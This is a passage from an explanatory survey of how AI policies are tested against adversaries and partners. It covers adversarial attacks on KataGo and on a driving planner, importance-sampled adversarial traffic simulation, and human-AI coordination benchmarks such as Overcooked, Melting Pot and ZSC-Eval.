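Rempe and colleagues got better results with the third version, which uses a small neural network to detect dangerous moments and then switches to other settings. It crashes as often as the original in ordinary scenes and keeps most of the improvement under attack. The attacks also showed that many head-on and rear-end crashes happened because the planner could not change lanes, which adjusting its settings would not fix.

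### A Go program that loses to a weak player

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. Go avoids the main difficulty of adversarial traffic because any legal move is fair, so an adversary needs no naturalness penalty.

Earlier experiments by Gleave and colleagues (2020) used simulated humanoid robots that learned to compete through self-play. Adversaries could beat these robots, often by provoking small changes in their actions. But the robots performed below human level, so they might have lost because of a general lack of skill.

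In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo also learned through self-play. It combines a search through possible continuations with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The number of visits, or search steps, determines how thoroughly it considers a move.

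The adversary started by playing random moves and trained in games against frozen copies of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to its weights. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally versions that searched further ahead.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games that followed.

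When Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the protected program, they found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training this adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

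Both adversaries beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but lost to human amateurs. The amateurs' wins serve the same purpose as STRIVE's second optimisation by showing that KataGo's defeats were avoidable. These results also show that an average rating is a poor guide to safety against a particular opponent.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which anyone had exploited the weakness. KataGo's own estimates gave little warning, typically putting its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

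A test without an adversary can easily miss such a failure. If one ordinary game in 100,000 reached this kind of position by chance, a test of 10,000 games would have a 90% chance of including none of these games.

How often a failure occurs can also change once people learn about it. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and used the same strategy without a computer to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Other players then beat several more Go programs in the same way. A failure rate estimated from games before the discovery would not have predicted these losses. The same problem arises with chatbots, because users may look for ways to mislead them, and some audits use adversarial simulated users to imitate this behaviour.

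In traffic, most drivers are not trying to cause a crash, so past behaviour is a better guide. But people might cut in front of driverless cars more often if they learn that these cars always give way.

### What later defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and by May 2023 it lost all 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version using 4,096 visits per move.

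Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether stronger defences would last in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained on more of these positions. They also put an older version through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack and KataGo learned to defend, and trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that processes the board differently from KataGo's. The table gives the results of newly trained adversaries against programs using 65,536 visits per move. The December 2023 version of KataGo is superhuman with 64 visits. The figure for that version comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the non-profit institute FAR.AI.

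| Defended program | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 78% |

The May version of KataGo was stronger and had more defensive training than the December version, but it also faced a different adversary. Each percentage depends on the attacker's skill as well as the defender's weakness, so KataGo did not necessarily become easier to beat.

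The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move but only 4% when it used 4,096. However, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computation to find attacks as to defend against them, so extending the defence to many more attacks would take a lot of computation.

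Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to counter, but KataGo did not learn a defence that worked against all of them. KataGo's developer confirmed in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the attack on the transformer program and one of the new attacks on KataGo still rely on a ring. One attack was of a new kind, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version with 512 visits but was less effective against deeper search.

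In 2026, KataGo's developers released transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement by a company that sells Go analysis, describes them as significantly stronger and less prone to misread complicated fights. This is evidence of better play in ordinary games, but KataGo's ordinary play was already excellent before anyone found the ring attack. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their percentages do not apply to the new networks. Their own transformer program lost to a ring attack, which suggests that switching to a transformer is not enough by itself to prevent such losses. The new networks may also benefit from years of training on ring positions, but measuring how much that helps would require training a new adversary against them.

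Wang and colleagues suggested that training against a varied population of opponents might work better than self-play. Results from the fighting game Street Fighter give this idea limited support. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents trained this way were harder to exploit than an agent trained for single-player games, but a newly trained adversary eventually won more than half its games against every agent in the comparison.

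### Reusing an adversary on another policy

Developers may want to attack one policy and reuse the results as a standard test for others. This saves a lot of computation, but it tends to make the other policies look safer than they are.

The Go experiments show how large the error can be. Wang and colleagues' ring adversary won 97% of games against KataGo but, without further training, only 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. All three programs had the same weakness, since the team's Go expert beat Leela Zero with the same strategy and other players beat ELF OpenGo. The adversary did worse against these two because it had learned the details of KataGo's replies. These win rates cannot show which program is the most robust, because only KataGo faced an adversary trained specifically against it.

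STRIVE's results may contain a similar bias. Rempe and colleagues describe generating their attacks against the planner's earlier settings. If the test attacks were generated the same way, the retuned planner's improvement from 68.6% to 51.4% may be partly due to facing attacks designed for those earlier settings. The attacking cars follow fixed paths, so the retuned planner may also avoid some crashes just by arriving later. A new search against the retuned planner would show how much of the improvement remains.

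A fair comparison therefore requires training a new attack on each policy with the same amount of computing. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) did this for agents that play a card game. Agents closely matched in direct play differed by 28 percentage points against opponents trained to beat them. As with Chen and colleagues' lane-change policies, the ordinary test had missed a large difference. But each agent was attacked in only one training run, so some of the gap may be due to luck in the search.

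Comparing policies under the same search budget can still be unfair if every search uses the same settings. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) studied attacks that distort what a policy observes, rather than attacks by other agents. It identified the most effective 5% of attack settings for each defended policy and found little overlap between these sets. An evaluator who tunes the attack on one policy and reuses those settings on the others may therefore rank the first policy too low.

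Running several independent searches for an adversary reduces the risk of concluding that a policy is safe because one attack failed. In three of Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, the new adversary did relatively poorly, and KataGo seemed to have become more robust. But the adversary from the last round beat all the earlier versions of KataGo, including the ones from those three rounds. The earlier adversaries had probably become stuck on inferior strategies.

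## Adversarial traffic corrected to real frequencies

Attacking a policy reveals ways it can fail but doesn't measure how often it fails in ordinary traffic. Measuring that by simulating ordinary traffic and counting the crashes takes a very large number of runs. The standard deviation of a count of k crashes is about √k, so measuring a crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence takes about 30 crashes (1.645/√30 = 0.30). American drivers average about 479,000 highway miles between crashes, so measuring the crash rate of an equally safe car this precisely would take about 14 million simulated miles.

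*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that it takes hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate that a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver. Testing may have to start again when the software changes. To reduce the driving needed, Feng, Yan and colleagues let most of the simulated traffic drive naturally while one car at a time attacks the car being tested. Because they know the probability of each attack, they can calculate what the crash rate would have been without the attacks.

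### One attacker at a time

The method starts with a model of natural driving that Feng and colleagues built from recordings of highway driving in Michigan. They sorted the recordings into six situations, such as following another car or changing lanes with a car alongside. For each combination of situation, speed and distance, they counted how often drivers chose each of 33 manoeuvres: a left lane change, a right lane change, or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. Once a second, the simulation picks a manoeuvre for every car at random according to these frequencies.

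The simulator then calculates the *criticality* of each manoeuvre that the cars near the tested car could make:

criticality = natural probability of the manoeuvre × probability that it leads to a crash with the tested car

The second factor depends on how the tested car will react, which the testers do not know in advance. They estimate it with a *surrogate*, a simple stand-in that follows the IDM and a standard lane-changing rule.

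For each nearby car, the simulator adds up the criticality of all its possible manoeuvres. The car with the highest total may attack if that total exceeds a threshold. With probability ε, the simulator still draws this car's manoeuvre from the natural frequencies. Otherwise, it chooses each manoeuvre with probability proportional to its criticality. All other cars drive naturally.

Suppose a car in the next lane normally carries on with probability 0.989, brakes with probability 0.01 and cuts in with probability 0.001, and that these manoeuvres lead to a crash with probability 0, 0.02 and 0.6. Multiplying each manoeuvre's probability by its crash probability gives criticalities of 0, 0.0002 and 0.0006, which become 0, 0.25 and 0.75 when scaled to add up to 1. With ε = 0.5, the car cuts in with probability 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.3755, or about 375 times as often as a real driver.

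The attacker never makes a manoeuvre that has zero probability under the natural model, because the criticality of such a manoeuvre is also zero. The method therefore needs no separate penalty for unnatural driving, unlike the searches in the previous section.

### Counting each crash at its natural frequency

Let x stand for everything the background cars do in one run. Write p(x) for its probability in natural traffic and q(x) for its probability in the test. The natural crash rate is

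F = Σ P(crash | x) p(x) = Σ P(crash | x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × q(x)

The second sum is an average over test runs in which each crash counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The total of these weights over the crashes in n test runs, divided by n, is therefore an estimate of F. This technique is called *importance sampling*. The weights are easy to calculate because p and q are equal wherever a car drove naturally, so the weight of a run is just the product of the ratios for the attacker's manoeuvres.

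If every crash that can happen in natural traffic can also happen in the test, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals F. If q(x) were zero for some crash, the second sum would leave that crash out. Keeping ε above zero prevents this.

Suppose that real drivers fail to yield once in 1,000 encounters, that test drivers fail to yield once in 2, and that 40% of these failures end in a crash. In 1,000 test runs, drivers fail to yield 500 times, causing 200 crashes, a raw rate of 20%. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 200 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0004, which equals the correct rate, 0.001 × 0.4. Reaching the same precision in natural traffic would take about 625,000 runs.

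But the figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from the natural model. If real drivers fail to yield once in 200 encounters, the true crash rate is 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002, five times the corrected estimate. The correction removes only the bias that the attacker introduced, so any bias in the natural model remains.

The remaining bias can also reverse the ranking of two policies. A second policy might cope with every failure to yield but crash in 0.001 of encounters for another reason, which the model represents correctly. The test would rate it as more dangerous than the first policy, with a crash rate of 0.001 compared with 0.0004, even though it would crash half as often as the first in real traffic.

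### When the variance explodes

An unbiased estimate is of little use if it varies too much from one test to the next. Its variance over n runs is

variance = (1/n) × [Σ P(crash | x) p(x)²/q(x) − F²]

if each x leads either always or never to a crash. The variance becomes very large when some kind of crash is much rarer in the test than in natural traffic. Suppose that such a crash happens in 1 of 10,000 natural runs but only 1 of a million test runs, which gives it a weight of 100. A test of 100,000 runs has a 90% chance of missing it entirely, and the estimate is then too low. If the crash does happen once, it adds 100/100,000 = 0.001 to the estimate, ten times too much. These errors cancel over many repetitions, but a developer who runs the test once will probably conclude that the car is safer than it is.

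Long runs make the problem worse because the weights multiply. If each altered manoeuvre multiplies the average squared weight by 1.1, altering 200 manoeuvres multiplies it by about 190 million. This is why Feng and colleagues let only one car attack, and only at critical moments. In their tests, the simulator altered less than 2% of the manoeuvres of nearby cars, or fewer than two manoeuvres per 400-metre run.

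### The 2021 highway tests

Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars on a highway. One followed the IDM and a lane-changing rule, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the number of 400-metre tests needed to measure each car's crash rate to within 30%.

| | Rule-based car | Learned car |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per crash in natural traffic | 513,000 | 1,540,000 |
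| Tests needed in natural traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Tests needed with corrected attacks | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Speed-up | about 500 times | about 6,000 times |

Before the correction, the learned car crashed in 4.6% of the test runs, nearly 300,000 times its rate in natural traffic. After the correction, the rate for each of five crash types matched the rate in the natural simulation to within the test's 30% precision, which is good evidence that the weights work. But both simulations use the same natural model, so the agreement is not evidence that the model resembles real traffic. Feng and colleagues compared the model's speeds and gaps with recordings, but not its crashes.

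They also conclude that the rule-based car is about as safe as a human driver, since its average of 513,000 miles per crash is close to the American average of 479,000. This comparison is weak because the natural model uses only recordings made in daylight on dry roads, and its cars cannot brake harder than 4 m/s². That limit rules out the hardest emergency stops, which could prevent a crash with the tested car or cause one.

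Ranking policies by near misses can also be misleading. In natural traffic, the learned car kept shorter distances and came closer to colliding than the rule-based car, but crashed only a third as often.

### Training the attacker to measure efficiently

In the 2021 method, engineers choose ε by hand, and the best value differed between the two cars. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, instead trained a neural network to set the probability of an attack at each critical moment. A run without a crash earns a reward of 0. A run with a crash earns

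reward = −(weight under the network's current policy) × (weight under the policy that generated the run)

On average, the reward equals minus the sum of p²/q over all crashes. That sum is the part of the variance that depends on the test, so maximising the reward makes the estimate as precise as possible.

Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because most moments of driving don't affect whether a crash happens. Dense reinforcement learning removes those moments from the training data and connects the remaining ones directly, so that the outcome of a run affects only the decisions that mattered. Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on a simpler task, causing as many crashes as possible. The dense method discarded 99.3% of the time steps and learned to cause more crashes, while the ordinary method made no progress.

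If the network generates its own training runs, the reward can also teach it to avoid crashes that carry large weights, since the highest possible reward is 0. Feng and colleagues found that an environment trained this way underestimated the crash rate. They solved the problem by generating the training runs with a separate, fixed policy that attacks with 1% probability at critical moments.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the trained environment needed an average of 91,000 tests, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. Its raw crash rate was about 20,000 times the natural rate, and the weights brought it back into agreement with the natural rate. But the natural rate of 1.58 crashes per 10 million tests comes from 234 million runs, which implies about 37 crashes. The comparison could therefore miss an error of up to about a quarter, and it is less precise for each type of crash. The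 speed-up was about 2,400 times at a simulated German roundabout and 940 times for trips of 25 km.

### A real car among virtual ones

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a 4 km highway loop and an urban test track in Michigan. The other cars existed only in a simulator, which sent their positions to the Lincoln by radio and drew them into its camera images, so simulated crashes did no damage. The estimates reached 30% precision after 156 tests on the highway loop and 117 on the urban track. Reaching that precision in natural traffic would have taken 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively.

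The experiment shows that the method can work with a physical car, but the crash rates are less informative. To save time, Feng and colleagues replaced the natural model based on recordings with randomised versions of the IDM and a lane-changing rule. With the original model, they would have needed around 10,000 laps, so the speed-up of more than 100,000 times depends on the simplification. They report no track tests in natural traffic to check the corrected rates against.

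### Adapting the test to a new car

The weights are correct whichever surrogate the engineers use, but a poor surrogate leads to attacks in the wrong situations. Yang and colleagues showed this with the overtaking manoeuvres described in the opening section, by testing an IDM car in an environment designed around a more cautious surrogate. That surrogate avoids some situations in which the IDM car crashes, so the test rarely produced them and the estimated crash rate stayed below the rate in natural traffic. The car looked too safe, much as other Go programs did when they faced an adversary trained against KataGo.

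Using three surrogates with different driving styles corrected the estimates for all three cars in the study. This test needed 27 to 36 times fewer runs than testing in natural traffic, and 43 to 46 times fewer when the mixture of surrogates was adjusted to each car. The method still relies on the surrogates to cover every situation in which the tested car might crash, which is hard to verify for a car whose weaknesses are unknown.

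Another approach is to leave the test unchanged and adjust the results afterwards with *control variates*. A control variate is a quantity that varies with the test result and whose true average the testers already know. Suppose that the test distribution q is a mixture of q₁, q₂ and so on, one for each surrogate. For each run, define

z₁ = q₁(x)/q(x) − 1

The average of z₁ over the test is zero, because the probabilities q₁(x) add up to 1. Subtracting a fixed multiple of z₁ from every weighted result therefore leaves the expected estimate unchanged, but it can make the results vary much less.

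In the ideal case, q₁ generates only crashes of the tested car, in proportion to their natural frequencies, so p(x) = F × q₁(x) for every crash. Each crash then has a weight of F × q₁(x)/q(x) = F(1 + z₁). A run without a crash has z₁ = −1 and counts as 0, which also equals F(1 + z₁). Subtracting F × z₁ leaves exactly F for every run, so the variance is zero. In practice, no surrogate is perfect, and a regression on the test results finds the best multiple to subtract for each one. The regression adapts the method to a new car without further tests.

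The number of control variates grows quickly with the length of a run. Ten surrogates and ten seconds of driving at ten steps a second would require about 10¹⁰² of them. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) therefore used only the critical moments, grouped runs by how many they contained, and analysed each group separately. Across 12 versions of the IDM, this reduced the number of runs needed by a further factor of ten on average. The smallest reduction, a factor of 6.8, occurred when the tested car was identical to one of the surrogates, because the original test already suited that car well.

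All the tested cars followed some version of the IDM, so the gain for a learned planner could be quite different. Control variates make an estimate more precise, but they cannot make up for crashes that never occurred in the test. Using a wider range of surrogates reduces the risk of missing a weakness.

### Checking the natural model against real crashes

These methods all aim to reproduce the crash rate implied by the natural model, so that model needs to be checked against real crashes. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) did this for NeuralNDE, a learned traffic model of a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Over about 15,000 simulated hours, its cars had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout.

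Much of this agreement comes from tuning. Without a safeguard, the network that predicts the cars' movements would cause far too many crashes. Whenever it predicts a crash in the next time step, NeuralNDE allows the crash with a certain probability and otherwise uses a second network to keep the cars apart. Yan and colleagues set this probability by repeating the calculation

new probability = old probability × real crash rate / simulated crash rate

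If the simulated crash rate is 50 times too high when every crash goes ahead, for example, the next version allows only one crash in 50. A separate probability for each type of crash then brings the mix of types into line with the real one. The agreement with real crash rates and types therefore shows mainly that the tuning worked.

Quantities that Yan and colleagues did not tune in this way are better evidence. The severity of the simulated crashes and the distances between cars in near misses closely match the real data. The distances and speeds of approaching cars when drivers give way also match closely.

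The real crash data are also incomplete. Yan and colleagues took crash types and severities from police reports. Such reports omit 30% to 40% of minor or non-injury crashes, according to *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025). A model tuned to match such an undercount would make the tested car look too safe.

Even a complete record of crashes between human drivers would not show how people respond to an automated car. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that people may drive differently around automated cars and that NeuralNDE may need further development to account for this.

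### Dangers that occur together

A simulator can reproduce the frequency of each danger correctly but not how often several occur together. Li, Cao and colleagues point out that simulators nearly always vary physical conditions independently. They argue that simulators can therefore match overall statistics yet miss the kinds of collision that kill people.

Suppose the road is slippery in 1% of encounters, visibility is poor in 1%, and a driver brakes late in 1%. If these conditions are independent, all three coincide once in a million encounters. But rain causes both slippery roads and poor visibility. If visibility is poor half the time when the road is slippery, and late braking remains independent, the three coincide in 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01 of encounters, or 50 in a million. An attacker might well find a crash that requires all three, but weights calculated as if the conditions were independent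 would reduce it to a fiftieth of its real frequency.

Li, Cao and colleagues recommend checking directly whether simulations include such combinations, rather than relying on the total distance driven. They also propose learning from near misses, which are much more common than crashes, but they concede there is no agreed way to convert near misses into a crash rate. A time to collision close to zero is clearly dangerous, but many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely. Their paper sets out a research programme and does not test whether these changes would make estimated crash rates more accurate.

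## Partners in a cooking game: copies, imitations and people

None of the driving studies discussed so far tested a policy among simulated drivers and then among real people in the same scenes. This comparison is easy in a computer game, because a person can take over the other player's controls. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial game in which players share a kitchen. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps. The cooks cannot occupy the same square, so they can block each other.

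The score measures how well the pair works together, which is only indirectly related to safety. When neither cook gives way in a corridor, the pair loses a few points, but the same behaviour may cause a robot and a warehouse worker to collide.

### Why copies agree with each other

One of the kitchens is a ring. The two cooks never meet head-on if they both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise. An agent that trains with copies of itself can settle on either direction, and its copy will always go the same way. Suppose a pair succeeds only when both cooks choose the same direction. The agent then succeeds every time with its copy, but only half the time with people who choose each direction equally often.

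Carroll and colleagues saw this in their self-play agents, which usually expected movement in one direction for any given part of the task and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only the upper of two pots, and waited for the person to deliver a soup from it while the person was filling the lower one. The self-play cars that gave way on a main road had a similar private convention.

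Such habits should do less harm in competitive games. In a small example by Carroll and colleagues, an agent expects its opponent to play the best move, which would give the agent a score of 3, and it scores 7 when the human blunders. In the cooperative version, it expects the human's best move and a score of 8, but scores 1 when the human does something else. An agent prepared for the worst-case opponent can only gain from an opponent's mistakes, while a cooperative agent can lose from its partner's. Self-play does not always prepare a competitive agent that well, as KataGo's defeats show.

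### Scores with a copy, a human model and 60 people

Carroll and colleagues designed most of their five kitchens to make coordination hard in different ways.

| Kitchen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily collide in a small space |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs |
| Coordination Ring | Both cooks travel around a narrow ring |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone |
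| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter beats carrying them around it |

The researchers recorded pairs of people in each kitchen, kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen and split them in half. They trained an imitation model on each half, using one as a training partner and the other, the held-out human model, as a test partner. The main comparison included agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a population of three, and a "human-aware" agent that learned by trial and error to play with the training partner.

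The self-play agents did very well with their copies and much worse with the held-out model, where they struggled to match even a plain imitation of human play. Carroll and colleagues call the drop drastic, but they published the scores as bar charts without listing the values.

Part of such a drop is not the agent's fault, because people are slower cooks than trained agents. Write J(π, h) for the score of policy π with partner h, and J\*(h) for the best score any policy could reach with that partner. Then

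J(π, π) − J(π, h) = [J(π, π) − J\*(h)] + [J\*(h) − J(π, h)]

The left side is how much the score with a copy overstates the score with the partner. On the right, the first bracket reflects the partner's limited skill and the second reflects poor coordination. If, for example, a policy scored 200 with a copy and 90 with a person, and the best possible policy scored 150 with that person, the overstatement would be 110 points, 60 of them from poor coordination. Carroll and colleagues estimated J\* for the held-out model by training an agent directly with it. That agent scored well above the self-play agents, so the model's limited skill explains only part of the drop.

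They then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than both rivals in three kitchens and about as high as the better rival in the other two. The tests with the held-out model had therefore identified the right winner but overstated its lead.

One likely reason is that people adapt, unlike the model. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents kept taking one route to the serving counter even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to keep clear. The human-aware agent's training partner was also probably more like the held-out model than a real person, since both models imitated the same sort of recordings. The comparison between simulation and people is not exact, because the agents in the two tests were trained with slightly different settings.

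Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games before their analysis. In some, people did nothing or stopped early. In many others, they ignored the soup and got in the agent's way, apparently to see what would make it fail. With the uncooperative games included, the human-aware agent's lead over self-play was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06 instead of 0.01). Leaving these games out makes sense in a study of cooperation, but a safety estimate should include such games because people will also test the limits of real products.

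### Varied training partners

Practice with an erratic partner might help an agent even if the partner does not resemble a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this an unlikely explanation of their results, but later work made it more plausible. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with a population of self-play agents and earlier, less skilled versions of them. This method, Fictitious Co-Play, uses no recordings of people. Its agents nevertheless scored significantly higher than agents trained with a human model, both with new artificial partners and with people.

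Partners that differ in skill may still all have the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen in which onion soup is the best choice, so partners trained to maximise the score learn to make it. A person who dislikes onions may collect only tomatoes, but the Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions anyway, which produces a worthless mixed soup.

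*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trained partners to follow different conventions and tested the resulting agent with 25 people in Coordination Ring. It was the only agent that scored better with these people than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045). In 2,349 of 5,000 situations from these games, one of the trained conventions had a probability above 50% of explaining the person's play. In the rest, several conventions may have fitted equally well, or people may have been doing something that no trained convention covered.

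An evaluator who creates test partners the same way as training partners can miss these gaps. For example, *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) trained a separate test population by the same procedure as its training population, although it also tested with people. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that populations trained by one method from different random starting points learned similar behaviour. Such test partners probably inflate the score, because they are new individuals of a kind the policy has already trained with.

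### Melting Pot's held-out populations

In Melting Pot, the suite of multiplayer games from the opening section, agents meet the background population only in the test. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) explain that designers decide how a background player, or bot, should behave and reward it for the corresponding events in the game. Simple code can combine several learned behaviours, as in a bot that cleans a polluted river only while others are cleaning it. The designers then watch 10 to 30 games and reject bots that have not learned the intended behaviour.

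These tests revealed failures that did not appear in self-play. In a game where cooperating is risky, some agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward did about as well in self-play as selfish agents. Among unfamiliar bots, their scores fell closer to those of an agent that moves at random, because they had learned only to cooperate and selfish bots exploited them.

The quality check compares each bot with its designer's intention, not with people, so a bot can pass and still be a poor stand-in for a human player. In one cooking scenario of the 2022 version, Agapiou and colleagues report that the random agent scored higher than every trained agent. The bots were competent cooks, and the random agent stayed out of their way while the trained agents interfered. The score accurately measured the team's output, but it didn't show that the random agent was a good cook.

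Leibo and colleagues also suggest measuring the background players' own rewards, since a drop in those rewards could indicate harm to the people they stand in for. This measure is closer to a safety measure than the tested agents' reward is. It adds no information in Overcooked, because both players receive the same points.

### ZSC-Eval: partners that require different responses

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried to make the choice of partners more systematic. ZSC stands for zero-shot coordination, which means working with a new partner without further training. They give each candidate partner the reward

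r_w = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where r is the ordinary game reward, each φ records whether an event has happened, such as picking up an onion, and each weight w makes the partner seek or avoid that event. At most three weights differ from zero. A second agent, which receives only r, trains alongside each candidate and learns an approximate *best response*, the behaviour that earns the most points with that partner.

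Partners who behave differently may still have the same best response. ZSC-Eval therefore selects partners by how much their best responses differ. It records how often each event happens under each best response as a vector θ, calculates K_ij = θ_i · θ_j for every pair, and looks for the group of partners whose K has the largest determinant. Suppose three best responses have the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The determinant is 1 × 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 for the first two and 1 for the first and last, so ZSC-Eval would select the first and last. Two identical responses would give 0. The method also adds earlier, less skilled versions of the selected partners.

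The evaluation then divides a tested agent's score with each partner by the best response's score with that partner. An agent that earns 60 points with a clumsy partner gets 0.75 if the best response earns 80. The same agent gets only 0.5 if it earns 120 with a skilled partner and the best response earns 240. In a football game, a self-play agent scored 0.20 on this measure, while six methods designed for unfamiliar partners scored between 0.66 and 0.81.

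To check the artificial partners against people, Wang, Zhang and colleagues collected valid data from 145 participants, who each played with seven agents in two kitchens. They compared how five training methods ranked when paired with people and with each of three kinds of artificial partner. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

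| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Held-out human model | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Self-play came last of the five methods with people and with every kind of test partner, which raises all these correlations. Without it, the correlations for Counter Circuit are 1.0 for ZSC-Eval, 0.2 for the human model and −0.8 for the self-play partners. With the self-play partners, the method that scored highest with people came last of the remaining four, and the one that scored lowest with people came first.

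This is good evidence against using self-play agents as test partners, but only modest evidence for ZSC-Eval. A random ranking of four methods would match the human ranking exactly one time in 24, and in the other kitchen ZSC-Eval tied with the human model. One of the ranked methods, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, also trains with partners whose rewards depend on events, much like ZSC-Eval's test partners. That may give it the same unfair advantage that Wang, Zhang and colleagues criticise in other tests.

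ZSC-Eval's averaging is also poorly suited to safety because it discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages only the rest. If an agent scores 0.8 with 16 of 20 partners and 0 with the other four, the result is 0.8. The ordinary mean would be 0.64, and a safety evaluator would also want to see the four failures.

### Can varied partners replace people?

Results with people depend on the kitchen as well as the agents. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) compared its agent, GOAT, with the previous best method. Their scores with people did not differ significantly in Counter Circuit, perhaps because both were close to the highest possible score. In a more complex kitchen, GOAT scored 38% higher. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found little difference between methods in two of the standard kitchens. A tie in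 an easy kitchen is therefore weak evidence that two agents are equally good partners.

Artificial partners also tend to leave out some of what people do. ZSC-Eval prevents sabotage by keeping the ordinary game reward in every partner's objective, so none of its partners behave like the people who deliberately got in the agent's way. People also behave differently with a machine than with each other. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), human pairs improved from one game to the next as they worked out a shared strategy, while human-AI pairs performed at a constant level. People playing with the agent also preferred to deliver dishes rather than put onions in the pot. A model trained on recordings of two people playing together, like Carroll and colleagues' human models, may miss these differences.

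Models of human players can also play badly, as in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give limited hints. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), plain imitation models scored zero in 11% to 76% of games with copies of themselves, depending on the version, while stronger human proxies did so in at most 0.34%. A good policy could therefore look bad when tested with plain imitation models as partners.

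Imitations that match people's overall style can still miss specific conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) found that imitation reproduced common human conventions but lost rarer ones that distinguish people from machines. The imitations played cards that nobody had hinted at, as people do, but in different situations. A policy that misunderstands such a move could therefore pass a test with these imitations and fail with people.

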